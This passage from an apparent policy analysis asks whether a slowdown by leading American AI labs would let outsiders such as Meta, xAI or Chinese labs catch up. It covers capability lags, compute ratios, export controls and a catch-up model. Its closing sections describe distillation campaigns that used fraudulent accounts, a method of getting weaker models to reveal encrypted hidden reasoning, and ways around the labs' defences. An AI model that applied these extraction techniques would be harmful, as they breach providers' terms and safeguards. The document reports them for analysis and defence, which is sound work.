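Staff have moved in both directions between incumbents and newcomers. Two of Murati's co-founders went back to OpenAI in January 2026. The incumbents have repeatedly bought back talent from newcomers, as with Inflection and Character.AI. During a slowdown, they might have less reason to do so, and more newcomers might survive.

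Chips would be slower to change hands, because the incumbents have reserved much of their supply years ahead. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing power from Amazon over seven years. A developer that has to pay for chips whether it uses them or not will probably switch them to other work, such as serving customers or safety research, so training less would free few of them for outsiders. But if the incumbents stopped ordering new capacity, newcomers could reserve data centers due to open a year or two later, a wait about as long as the slowdown Amodei has in mind.

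A long pause could release chips much faster. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years, starting in 2027. That is about $60 billion a year, or 1.5 times OpenAI's annualized revenue in mid-2026. The contract makes sense only if sales keep growing fast. If a pause stopped that growth and OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would have data centers without a customer and a strong incentive to rent them cheaply to anyone. Leakage of chips could therefore stay near zero in a mild slowdown but jump in a severe one.

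A slowdown's effect on investment depends on how investors expect it to end. If only a few companies have agreed to it, a newcomer may have a rare chance to overtake them, and investors may pay generously to back it. Under the law Amodei proposed in November, however, a newcomer would become subject to the limits as it approached the frontier. Investors could still profit if it caught up, but they could no longer count on it getting ahead.

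### Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI are hard to classify as either incumbents or outsiders. Both have signed the White House Accord, but neither has agreed to any limit on how fast it develops AI.

Meta has chips, money and famous researchers, but these have not been enough to put it clearly at the front. Its Llama models, once the most downloaded in the world, had almost disappeared from OpenRouter by April 2026. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, ten months later. Meta also bought Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, for more than $2 billion, but the Chinese government ordered it to undo the purchase.

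Meta would be among the outsiders best placed to expand if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to slow down without it. It took in about $200 billion in 2025, nearly all from advertising, so it does not need to sell AI to pay for training. Meta and xAI already have large data centers of their own, so neither would have to wait for the incumbents' contracts to run out. A start-up founded at the time of the agreement would spend its first year or two acquiring the money and data centers it needed.

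An agreement among the American leaders therefore depends heavily on whether these two join. If they stay out, the members would face domestic rivals that could speed up within months, whatever happened to the price of AI. The other American newcomers would mostly have to raise billions and wait for chips before they could pose much of a threat.

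## Chinese labs and state projects: their distance from the frontier and their room to expand

Most people who say that a slowdown would hand the lead to someone else mean China. The third premise requires that Chinese developers could reach the frontier in time. That depends on how far behind they are and how much they could expand if American developers slowed down. Their ability to expand corresponds to the elasticity of fringe supply in cartel theory, and chips currently seem to limit it more than money does.

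### How far behind Chinese models are

A follower's lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level of capability. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general capability. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Epoch AI also tracks open-weight models. The best of these are nearly all Chinese, and since January 2026 they have been about four months behind the best closed models.

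Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models themselves. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking ability, and so does Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, gives the longest estimate of the gap.

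| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general index, since 2023 | 7 months on average (from 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, same index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 with closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
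| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese and Western models, if distillation becomes harder | Up to 9 months |

Estimates of the gap differ partly because they rely on different tests. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 came within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three mathematics tests, but scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on a programming test that CAISI keeps secret.

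CAISI combines these different results by estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty. A model's chance of solving a task depends on the gap between the two. By this measure, GPT-5.5 would solve more than 90% of the tasks that V4 has a 50% chance of solving.

Developers can train for tests whose questions are public, sometimes without meaning to. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports an analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. In one exception in June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 beat GPT-5.5, then two months old, on a new test of office work that Z.ai could not have trained for.

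CAISI's results also suggested that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that Artificial Analysis's index showed a steady gap, and suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. But CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, so it could not simply pick the ones on which V4 did badly.

A model can be near the frontier overall but far behind in one field. Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's general index in July. That month, UK AISI and CAISI had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On average, K3 reached step 17, while the best American models, with their safeguards switched off, reached step 28.5. The American models also turned about 20 of 41 browser flaws into full control of the target, while K3 managed none. For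 a slowdown meant to prevent dangerous abilities, the lag in those abilities matters more than the lag in office work.

A lag in months can also understate how much progress a developer must make to catch up. The four-month gap for open-weight models was equal to 8 points on Epoch's index. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so it normally takes about seven months to gain 8 points. The two figures can differ because the frontier rises in jumps. A big American release widens the gap in points at once, but the lag in months grows only as time passes. If the leaders stopped, a Chinese developer advancing at the frontier's usual speed would need about seven months, rather than four, to catch up.

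All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test. An essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often wait months to release their best models, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The two months are the essayist's guess, but the American companies do hold models back. AI Central's *A week of new models* describes how Anthropic gave about forty partners access to Mythos Preview in April. Fable 5 reached the public only in June.

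Changes in testing methods make the gap hard to track over time. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring every model with one fixed set of tests, because each test reflects the period in which it was made. Once all good models score near the top of an old test, the gap on that test disappears. But when the tests are replaced, old and new scores can't be compared directly. GPT-5.5 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's index in April, and K3 overtook it in July. K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, now scores only 47 because Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests.

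Tom's Hardware's November article contrasts K3.1 Pro's score of 47 with 65 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, but notes that Chinese models do worse on some of the tests that Artificial Analysis recently added. It also cites a gap of six to seven months from Epoch as if it covered general capability, but that figure appears to be Barry's, which covers only hacking. The nine-month figure is a forecast of what may happen if Chinese developers can no longer learn much from American models' outputs.

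Allowing for unreleased models, a general lag of six to nine months fits most of this evidence.

### What the compute ratios count

American developers have far more computing power than Chinese ones, but the published ratios differ widely because they are based on different comparisons. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* compare whole countries. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) compares the countries and also compares one leading American lab with a Chinese counterpart. ChinaTalk reports a comparison of the top labs by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

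| Source | What it counts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, May 2025 | All AI computing power in each country | 77% to 12%, or about 6 to 1 |
| Astral Codex Ten, November 2025 | Total calculations per second in each country | 10 to 1 |
| Parrack, October 2026 | All AI computing power in each country | 9 to 1 |
| Parrack, October 2026 | One leading lab in each country | About 3.5 to 1 |
| IFP, 2026 | The top labs, including chips that Chinese labs rent abroad | 16 to 1 |

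A national total includes the chips that run finished models for customers, so it does not show how many chips any developer has for building its next model. IFP and Parrack both compare labs, but their ratios differ widely. IFP seems to compare the top American labs as a group with the Chinese ones, and the United States has more companies with very large data centers.

Research speeds up by a smaller factor than computing power grows, because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Parrack estimates that a lab with 3.5 times the computing power does research about 1.9 times as fast, so speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. By the same rule, 16 times the computing power would make research about four times as fast.

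IFP instead looked at how capability has grown with computing power. Each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so even a ratio of 16 to 1 gives a lead of only about 13 months. The actual lag is shorter, and IFP attributes this largely to distillation.

A shortage of chips may also restrict serving a model to customers more than training it. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares a country with little computing power to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still build a flagship product but not in large numbers. Even American developers spend only a fraction of their computing power on training frontier models, so a Chinese developer might build one that it could not offer to many customers. It would still need a great deal of computing power for experiments before the final training run, and serving fewer customers would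 not reduce that need.

### Export controls, rented chips and Huawei

The United States and its allies stop China from buying the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chinese developers have partly got around these controls by renting chips abroad. Data center operators elsewhere in Asia can legally buy Nvidia chips, and Chinese companies can use them over the internet without importing them.

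This autumn the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, reports that Z.ai has postponed releases for lack of chips while data centers in the region have spare capacity. If this secondhand account of the delays is right, American rules are keeping Z.ai from using that capacity. More revenue from customers would not change that, so these developers probably could not expand much to meet extra demand while the rules remain in place. IFP's ratio of 16 to 1 counted rented chips, so it would be higher without them.

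Governments can also loosen export controls. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, an older chip than the ones American developers were then installing. Smugglers bring other chips into China. The leakage rate during a slowdown would depend partly on how Washington enforced its rules.

China's own chips are the main alternative. SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML has built, so it gets fewer working chips from each wafer, and those chips perform worse. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that SMIC will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. Huawei designs the best-known Chinese AI chips. Its forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs about 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. The Ascend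 has half as much memory as Rubin and moves data in and out of that memory about a fifth as fast.

A developer can make up for weak chips by using more of them, if it can get enough. AI Central reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on chips from Huawei and another Chinese company, Cambricon, after using Nvidia's for its R1 model in 2025. Huawei confirmed only that its chips had "supported" V4, which doesn't necessarily mean they did all the training. If AI Central is right, Chinese chips are already good enough to train a model about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek would need far more of them to keep up with later American models, and SMIC's factories can't easily supply that many.

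### Talent, electricity and data

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, concludes that none of China's supposed advantages in engineers, power stations and data would matter much during a slowdown. People who think China will catch up anyway often point to these advantages.

Some prominent researchers have gone back to China, including Moonshot's founder and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. But of 100 Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Qian reports that Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as American ones and can offer researchers fewer chips for experiments. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

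The 87% figure covers only people who had already moved to the United States, so it leaves out the growing number of researchers who train and stay in China. DeepSeek's small staff could also be a sign of strength, since it built V4 with so few people. Qian makes a stronger case that migration is too slow to change who leads within a year or two.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that industry uses almost two thirds of it and that China has less per person. Electricity per person is a poor measure of how many data centers a country can run, but her main argument does not depend on it. Without advanced chips, a data center cannot get much computing power from its electricity. Cheap electricity helps China run less efficient chips, so it would matter more if Huawei could supply them in large numbers.

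**Data.** Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and apps such as WeChat keep other companies from collecting what their users write. American and Chinese developers therefore start from largely the same Western web pages. Raw text has also become less important. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that pretraining took 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power in early 2024 and projects 7% for late 2026. The firm expects the share for post-training, in which developers teach a model particular skills, to rise from 5% to 55% over the same period. Post-training needs specialized tasks and examples, and China's industry for producing them is young.

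Several people in Washington told Qian that the United States should get further ahead of China before slowing down, but when she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody could give a clear answer. If every lead feels too small, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against slowing down, however large the measured lead is. She thinks people keep fearing that the lead is too small because they treat China's plans as achievements and a few successes as typical.

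Her evidence for the fear comes mostly from conversations, and some reasons for caution remain. Nobody outside the companies can measure unreleased models, and a theft could wipe out a lead overnight. She also writes that Epoch's index shows China nowhere close to catching up, which is hard to reconcile with the four-month gap Epoch has found for open-weight models this year. But she is right that people who use the argument about outsiders rarely say what size of lead would change their minds, so no measurement can prove them wrong.

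### The case that China has caught up

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is the best evidence against a comfortable American lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). American officials had been counting on a lead of six to 12 months. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up.

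By September K3 had fallen to ninth on Artificial Analysis's list. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) attributes the drop to newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. If those companies had been slowing down, some of those models would have come later, so K3's July rank may be a better guide than its September rank to where Chinese developers would stand during a slowdown.

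Chinese developers have also needed much less computing power than the ratios suggest. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about 4 × 10^24 calculations. xAI probably used more than a hundred times as many for Grok 4, released four months earlier. The two models scored 145 and 147 on Epoch's index, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Moonshot may have saved work by learning from American models, but it still came close to a frontier model with far less computing power.

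Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence reaches a similar conclusion from more recent results. He calculates in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* that the best Chinese model trailed the American leader by 3% on the LiveBench tests, down from 15% earlier in the year. He credits Chinese researchers' skill at adapting models to the chips they have, and doubts that export controls can protect the American lead for long. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* likewise calls it hubris to think the United States can lock in its advantages. Anthropic describes a possible 2028 in which Washington leaves gaps in the controls and Chinese companies catch up, though it competes with those companies and campaigns for tighter controls.

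A Chinese model can score within 3% of the leaders and still be months behind them. V4 came just as close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics while it was eight months behind overall. K3 was also much worse than the leaders at hacking, the ability that most alarmed governments this year. No Chinese model had topped Epoch's index by the end of 2025. K2 Thinking and K3 show that a Chinese developer can come close to the frontier with few chips, but they don't show that it could then advance the frontier alone.

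The case for premise 3 is therefore stronger for reaching today's frontier than for passing it. If the American leaders stopped completely, a Chinese developer could probably reach their present level within a year or so, provided it could still get enough chips. If they only slowed down, it would have to advance faster than them to catch up, while using a fraction of their computing power.

### State projects

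Unlike the outsiders in the dominant-firm model, a government may fund AI because it fears a rival's weapons or spies, regardless of what customers will pay. Restraint by American companies might not affect such a project, just as the scientists' moratorium did not affect the Soviet weapons program. It could instead make officials feel less threatened, or persuade them that they have a rare chance to get ahead. An estimate of leakage based on prices would not account for any of these possibilities.

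A government can also order companies to give up their chips, so the ratio of computing power between individual labs may change. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and the United States has 9, and one American lab controls a tenth of the American total, or 0.9. A Chinese lab with 3.5 times less has about 0.26. If Beijing gave that lab half of China's computing power, it would have 0.5, and the American lab's advantage would fall from 3.5 times to 1.8. By Parrack's estimate, the American lab would then do research about 1.35 times as fast as the Chinese lab, down from 1.9 times. With all of China's computing power, the Chinese project would have slightly more than the American lab.

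Pooling would achieve less in practice, because China's chips come from several makers and sit in many data centers, while a large training run works best on identical chips close together. Companies that lost their chips could not serve their customers. The United States could respond by pooling its own chips, although Parrack considers the possibility that only China could do this.

Beijing does not appear to be concentrating its chips in this way. On the podcast Your Undivided Attention, the China analyst Matt Sheehan rejected the idea that Xi Jinping personally dictates AI policy. Another argument in the episode was that a leader who wanted a Manhattan Project for AI would be unlikely to tell local officials across the country to deploy it. This is weak evidence, since a government can encourage ordinary uses in public and fund a military project in secret. But a secret project would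 have to take chips from other uses, and China has few to spare.

Other governments have announced large data center projects, but only part of the planned capacity has been built. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States presented a plan for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Its developers aimed to open the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the total, in 2026. OpenAI is a partner in that stage, so the chips there would partly serve a company already at the frontier. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, planned 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2030, starting with 18,000 Nvidia chips. Both countries need American permission to import such chips, so neither could expand quickly if the United States objected.

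The European Commission proposed in February 2025 to help pay for several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Europe's largest public machine operating later that year, the German supercomputer JUPITER, had about 24,000 Nvidia chips, shared by scientists in many fields. A training run of 10^26 calculations, the size given in China's draft export rules, would occupy the whole machine for about four months. Europe could therefore train one model of 2025 scale if it set aside most other research on JUPITER, but it would have little computing time left for the experiments needed before the training run.

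The American government could become an outsider to an agreement among companies. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or surpasses people at every mental task. A year later Trump created the Genesis Mission, ordering the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data for AI research. The order did not pool the companies' chips, which far outnumber the government's. A federal project to reach the frontier would probably have to use the data centers and staff of the companies that had agreed to slow down.

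## Followers that learn from the leaders

The fourth premise is that outsiders could reach the frontier even if the leaders slow down. Oil producers outside OPEC had their own fields, rigs and engineers, and needed only the high price from OPEC. AI developers behind the frontier may also need the leaders' work, and leaders that slow down produce less of it.

Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that some experts compare Chinese developers to a water-skier, who sometimes moves faster than the boat but never passes it. The comparison implies that if American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would too. But Chinese developers also do their own research, so this holds only to the extent that they borrow their progress, and nobody has directly measured how much of it they borrow.

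### How advances spread

Diffusion covers all the ways a leader's advances help followers. Distillation, in which a follower trains its model on the outputs of a leader's model, gets most of the attention. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the follower can target particular skills because it chooses the prompts.

Distillation saves a follower the computing power that the leader used on failed attempts. Leaders now teach their models many skills by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a hard problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. A follower that obtains the finished solutions can train on those alone. The Hindustan Times cites a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model.

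Followers also copy methods. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), several other developers built their own within months, some with several times less computing power. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) takes both cases as evidence that methods spread quickly, partly because one developer's success shows others that the effort is worthwhile. A follower that knew the method immediately would still need to train its model, which might take three months. MiniMax and Z.ai use more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so they still need to do research even though they can copy.

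A follower can save a good deal of money on training materials by waiting. Frontier developers pay high prices for the newest datasets and for practice environments, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. ChinaTalk reports that the suppliers often sell the same materials more widely a few months later, for far less.

Researchers take what they know with them when they change employers, and they share some of it through gossip. Spies can steal research secrets or a model's weights. Stolen weights would immediately give a follower the leader's current model, but not necessarily the skill to build the next one.

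Most of these channels would stay open for a while after a leader stopped. Followers could still distill its existing models, and secrets that had not leaked could leak later. But followers could not use these channels to get beyond what the leader had already done.

### How long a follower needs to catch up

Gan, in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds this limit into a model of two developers. The capability gap G is the distance between them on a scale of capability. The follower's speed is

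a + δG

Here a is the progress the follower makes each month through its own research, and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. A follower far behind gains a lot from diffusion. As it catches up, that gain falls to zero, and it advances only through its own research.

Suppose the leader stops when the gap is G₀. The gap then shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

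The solution is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower has caught up when G(t) is zero. Solving for t gives the catch-up time, which is how long a follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped now:

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG₀/a)

The lag, by contrast, looks backward. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, both were advancing at a + δG₀, so the leader took G₀/(a + δG₀) months to cover the distance between them. Let u be δG₀/a, the follower's borrowed progress divided by its own. Then

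T / lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

When a follower borrows almost nothing, u is close to zero and the ratio is close to 1, so a follower six months behind needs about six months to catch up after the leader halts. The ratio rises with the amount the follower borrows, because it has less and less left to copy once the leader has stopped.

Gan's main case has a lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve months. Because the catch-up time is twice the lag, u must be about 3.9, and borrowed progress is then 3.9/4.9 of the total, or 80%. The formulas also give the follower's path as it catches up.

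| Months since the leader stopped | Gap remaining | Follower's speed compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 59% | 67% |
| 6 | 31% | 45% |
| 9 | 12% | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. It then advances beyond the leader's work at a fifth of its former speed.

Gan took the twelve-month catch-up time as an input from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters chose it by judgment for a worked example. The 80% follows from it by arithmetic, so citing that figure as evidence that China depends on American work would be circular. With the same six-month lag, a catch-up time of eight months would imply that the follower borrows 45% of its progress, and 18 months would imply 94%. The result depends as much on the lag. If the catch-up time stays at twelve months, a lag of four months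 implies 94% and a lag of eight months implies 58%.

Gan also runs a fuller version, in which computing power keeps growing and better models speed up research. Gan fits this version to the same two inputs, so the borrowed share is 81%.

### A leader that slows down without stopping

If the leader keeps moving at a speed ν, it widens the gap by ν each month while the follower narrows it:

dG/dt = ν − a − δG

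The gap stops changing when the two sides balance, at

G* = (ν − a)/δ

If ν is at least a, this resting gap is zero or more and the follower never overtakes. If ν is smaller, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader reaches its final goal first. The next table applies the formulas to the case above, with a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time.

| Leader's speed compared with before | Resting gap compared with before | Catch-up time at the resting gap |
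|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 12 months |
| 50% | 37% | 6.8 months |
| 25% | 6% | 1.6 months |
| 10% | None: the follower overtakes after about 16 months | |
| 0 | None: the follower overtakes after 12 months | |

The leader stays ahead as long as it moves at a fifth of its old speed or more. But at a quarter of its old speed its lead is worth little, because the follower could catch up within weeks if the leader stopped completely. The gap changes gradually, moving half the remaining distance to its steady level about every five months.

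In Gan's fuller version, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed, measured at the same date and level of capability. Research speed in this version rises with the square root of computing power, so the leader needs very little computing power to stay ahead. It normally gives 50% of its computing power to capability research and could cut that share to 0.86% without losing the lead. If it cut the share to 0.5%, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

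Whether a follower eventually overtakes a slow leader depends only on the follower's own research, because the condition for overtaking does not contain δ. Better protection against copying makes catching up take longer, but does not change whether it leads to overtaking.

### Estimates of what Chinese developers borrow

In the most detailed estimate, the Institute for Progress (IFP) calculated that computing power alone should put the top American laboratories about 13 months ahead. ChinaTalk reports that IFP estimates distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap, which leaves a lag close to Epoch AI's average of seven months.

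IFP calibrated the 6.5 months against scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. DeepSeek trained several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on R1's outputs. Epoch AI collected the scores below, which are for a competition mathematics test (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The sizes are the number of parameters a model uses for each token.

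| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 itself | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, middle | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much computing power distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI finds that reaching the same score without distillation would take several times as much pretraining for GPQA and hundreds of times as much or more for MATH. It estimates a saving of several times across a broad range of skills, which it doubts would make up for having a tenth of the computing power.

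IFP's figure of 6.5 months fits that range. If 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months, so 6.5 months corresponds to a fourfold saving. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other techniques, beat comparable models with a sixth of the training data. Epoch AI treats that as an upper bound, and on IFP's scale a sixfold saving would be worth about eight months. The range and IFP's figure both rely on the R1 experiments, in which a developer taught small models from its own larger one, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A company trying to match the frontier with its largest model may gain less.

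Other estimates are rougher. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told the Hindustan Times that the gap, which the article puts at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk's essayist thinks American work contributes somewhat more in total than IFP's 6.5 months, since IFP counts only distillation, not cheap data, theft or copied techniques. *America First*, in mtslive, argues that Chinese progress follows American progress, but admits that this is speculation and asks for someone to measure how much of it does.

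*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, argues that the steady lag is a sign of copying, because independent inventors would not stay a few months behind year after year. The institute campaigns for tighter controls. Its inference is weak, because the lag between two countries would also stay constant if their computing power grew at the same rate, which is roughly how Epoch AI explains the gap.

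IFP and Gan also describe different kinds of follower. IFP's steady 13-month lead implies that Chinese developers working alone would advance as fast as the Americans, 13 months behind. Gan's follower, working alone, would advance at a fifth of the leader's speed and fall further behind every month.

The difference between Gan's account and IFP's matters little if the leader stops, but a great deal if it only slows down. On IFP's figures, Chinese developers would need at most 13 months to reach a halted frontier, close to Gan's twelve. If the leader instead continues at half speed, it stays ahead indefinitely on Gan's account. On IFP's figures, a follower with no help would catch up after 26 months if its computing power kept growing as before, and one starting from today's smaller gap would take no longer. A slowdown of a year or two would probably be safe on either account, but whether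 a longer one is safe depends on which account is right.

### The campaigns that American companies have disclosed

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's output.

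MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes, runs and corrects software with little supervision. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is good evidence that followers value the leader's newest work over its older work, and a slowdown would give them fewer new models to learn from.

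Alibaba's campaigns were larger. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes a letter in which Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba were behind 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic reported in September an Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering and long tasks. The Hindustan Times puts the total for five Chinese firms at more than 180 million messages in five months.

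The US government has gone further than the companies. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused six Chinese developers and called distillation "the core" of their strategy, "not merely a supplement".

Several leading Chinese laboratories reject this account, according to Tom's Hardware. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Moonshot told Chinese media Kimi K3 had improved because of changes to its architecture (the design of the network), and denied that the gains came from distillation. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that distillation is a widely accepted technique and that Washington has made a political issue of it. American developers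 distill their own models, and the dispute is over distilling a competitor's without permission. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all consider this a breach of their terms of service.

OpenAI's evidence against Moonshot shows how hard it is to tell how much an extraction campaign helped a model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users trying to extract hidden reasoning, with peaks on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI said the attempts did not necessarily succeed. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, so anything those users obtained at the peak can't have contributed much to K3. Anthropic's accusations against Moonshot go back to at least February, early enough for the data to have helped K3, but they establish that someone collected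 the data and don't show how much it improved the model.

All these figures come from companies that compete with the accused. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of what a follower gained. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distill R1.

### Defences and what they leave in view

The leaders' main defence is to hide their models' reasoning. A reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps before it answers, but customers usually see only a summary. Distillers value the full steps most because they show another model how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is.

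Until this summer there was a way around this. The companies sent customers the reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software returned it with the next request so that the model could pick up where it left off. In early July, researchers showed that a weaker model from the same company would write out the reasoning in plain text if they gave it the encrypted block. The method worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and stopped working after the researchers reported it.

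Anthropic has since tied each block of reasoning on several of its models to the account that created it, according to its help page. Distillers it bans can no longer simply move their collection to a new account. Anthropic also runs a two-stage filter for extraction attempts and limits or bans persistent offenders. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports the company's claim that harvested data has fallen by 90% to 99%. OpenAI tested its defences with automated attackers. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that these attackers recovered hidden reasoning in 54.0% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra as first released, but only 0.2% on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

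These results come from the companies' own tests, and Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that Anthropic does not know how long its defences will last. The 90% to 99% figure refers to reasoning tokens and does not mean that Chinese developers learn that much less from Claude. If a distiller had been collecting 100 billion tokens, a 96% cut would still leave 4 billion, which was enough for R1.

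Distillers have other options too. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese gray market in which resellers provide access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved a great deal when trained on these reconstructions.

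**Coding is the hardest skill to hide.** When Claude works on a customer's software, it has to tell the customer's computer which files to change and which tests to run. The customer can record these steps even if the reasoning behind them stays secret. A follower can then run the resulting code, keep the examples that work, and continue with reinforcement learning of its own. If the task is instead a mathematics problem whose answer is a single number, a follower who can't see the reasoning gets almost nothing useful.

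The defences are therefore weakest where they matter most to a slowdown for safety. A model that programs well can help build its successor or break into other people's systems, and coding is also what MiniMax and Alibaba targeted.

The leaders lose money when they block distillers, because distillers are paying customers. Oil cartels never had to turn away this kind of business. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic might give up 5% to 7% of its revenue. At its August sales rate, that is $3.3 billion to $4.6 billion a year, which is about the same as or somewhat more than Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax together earned at the time.

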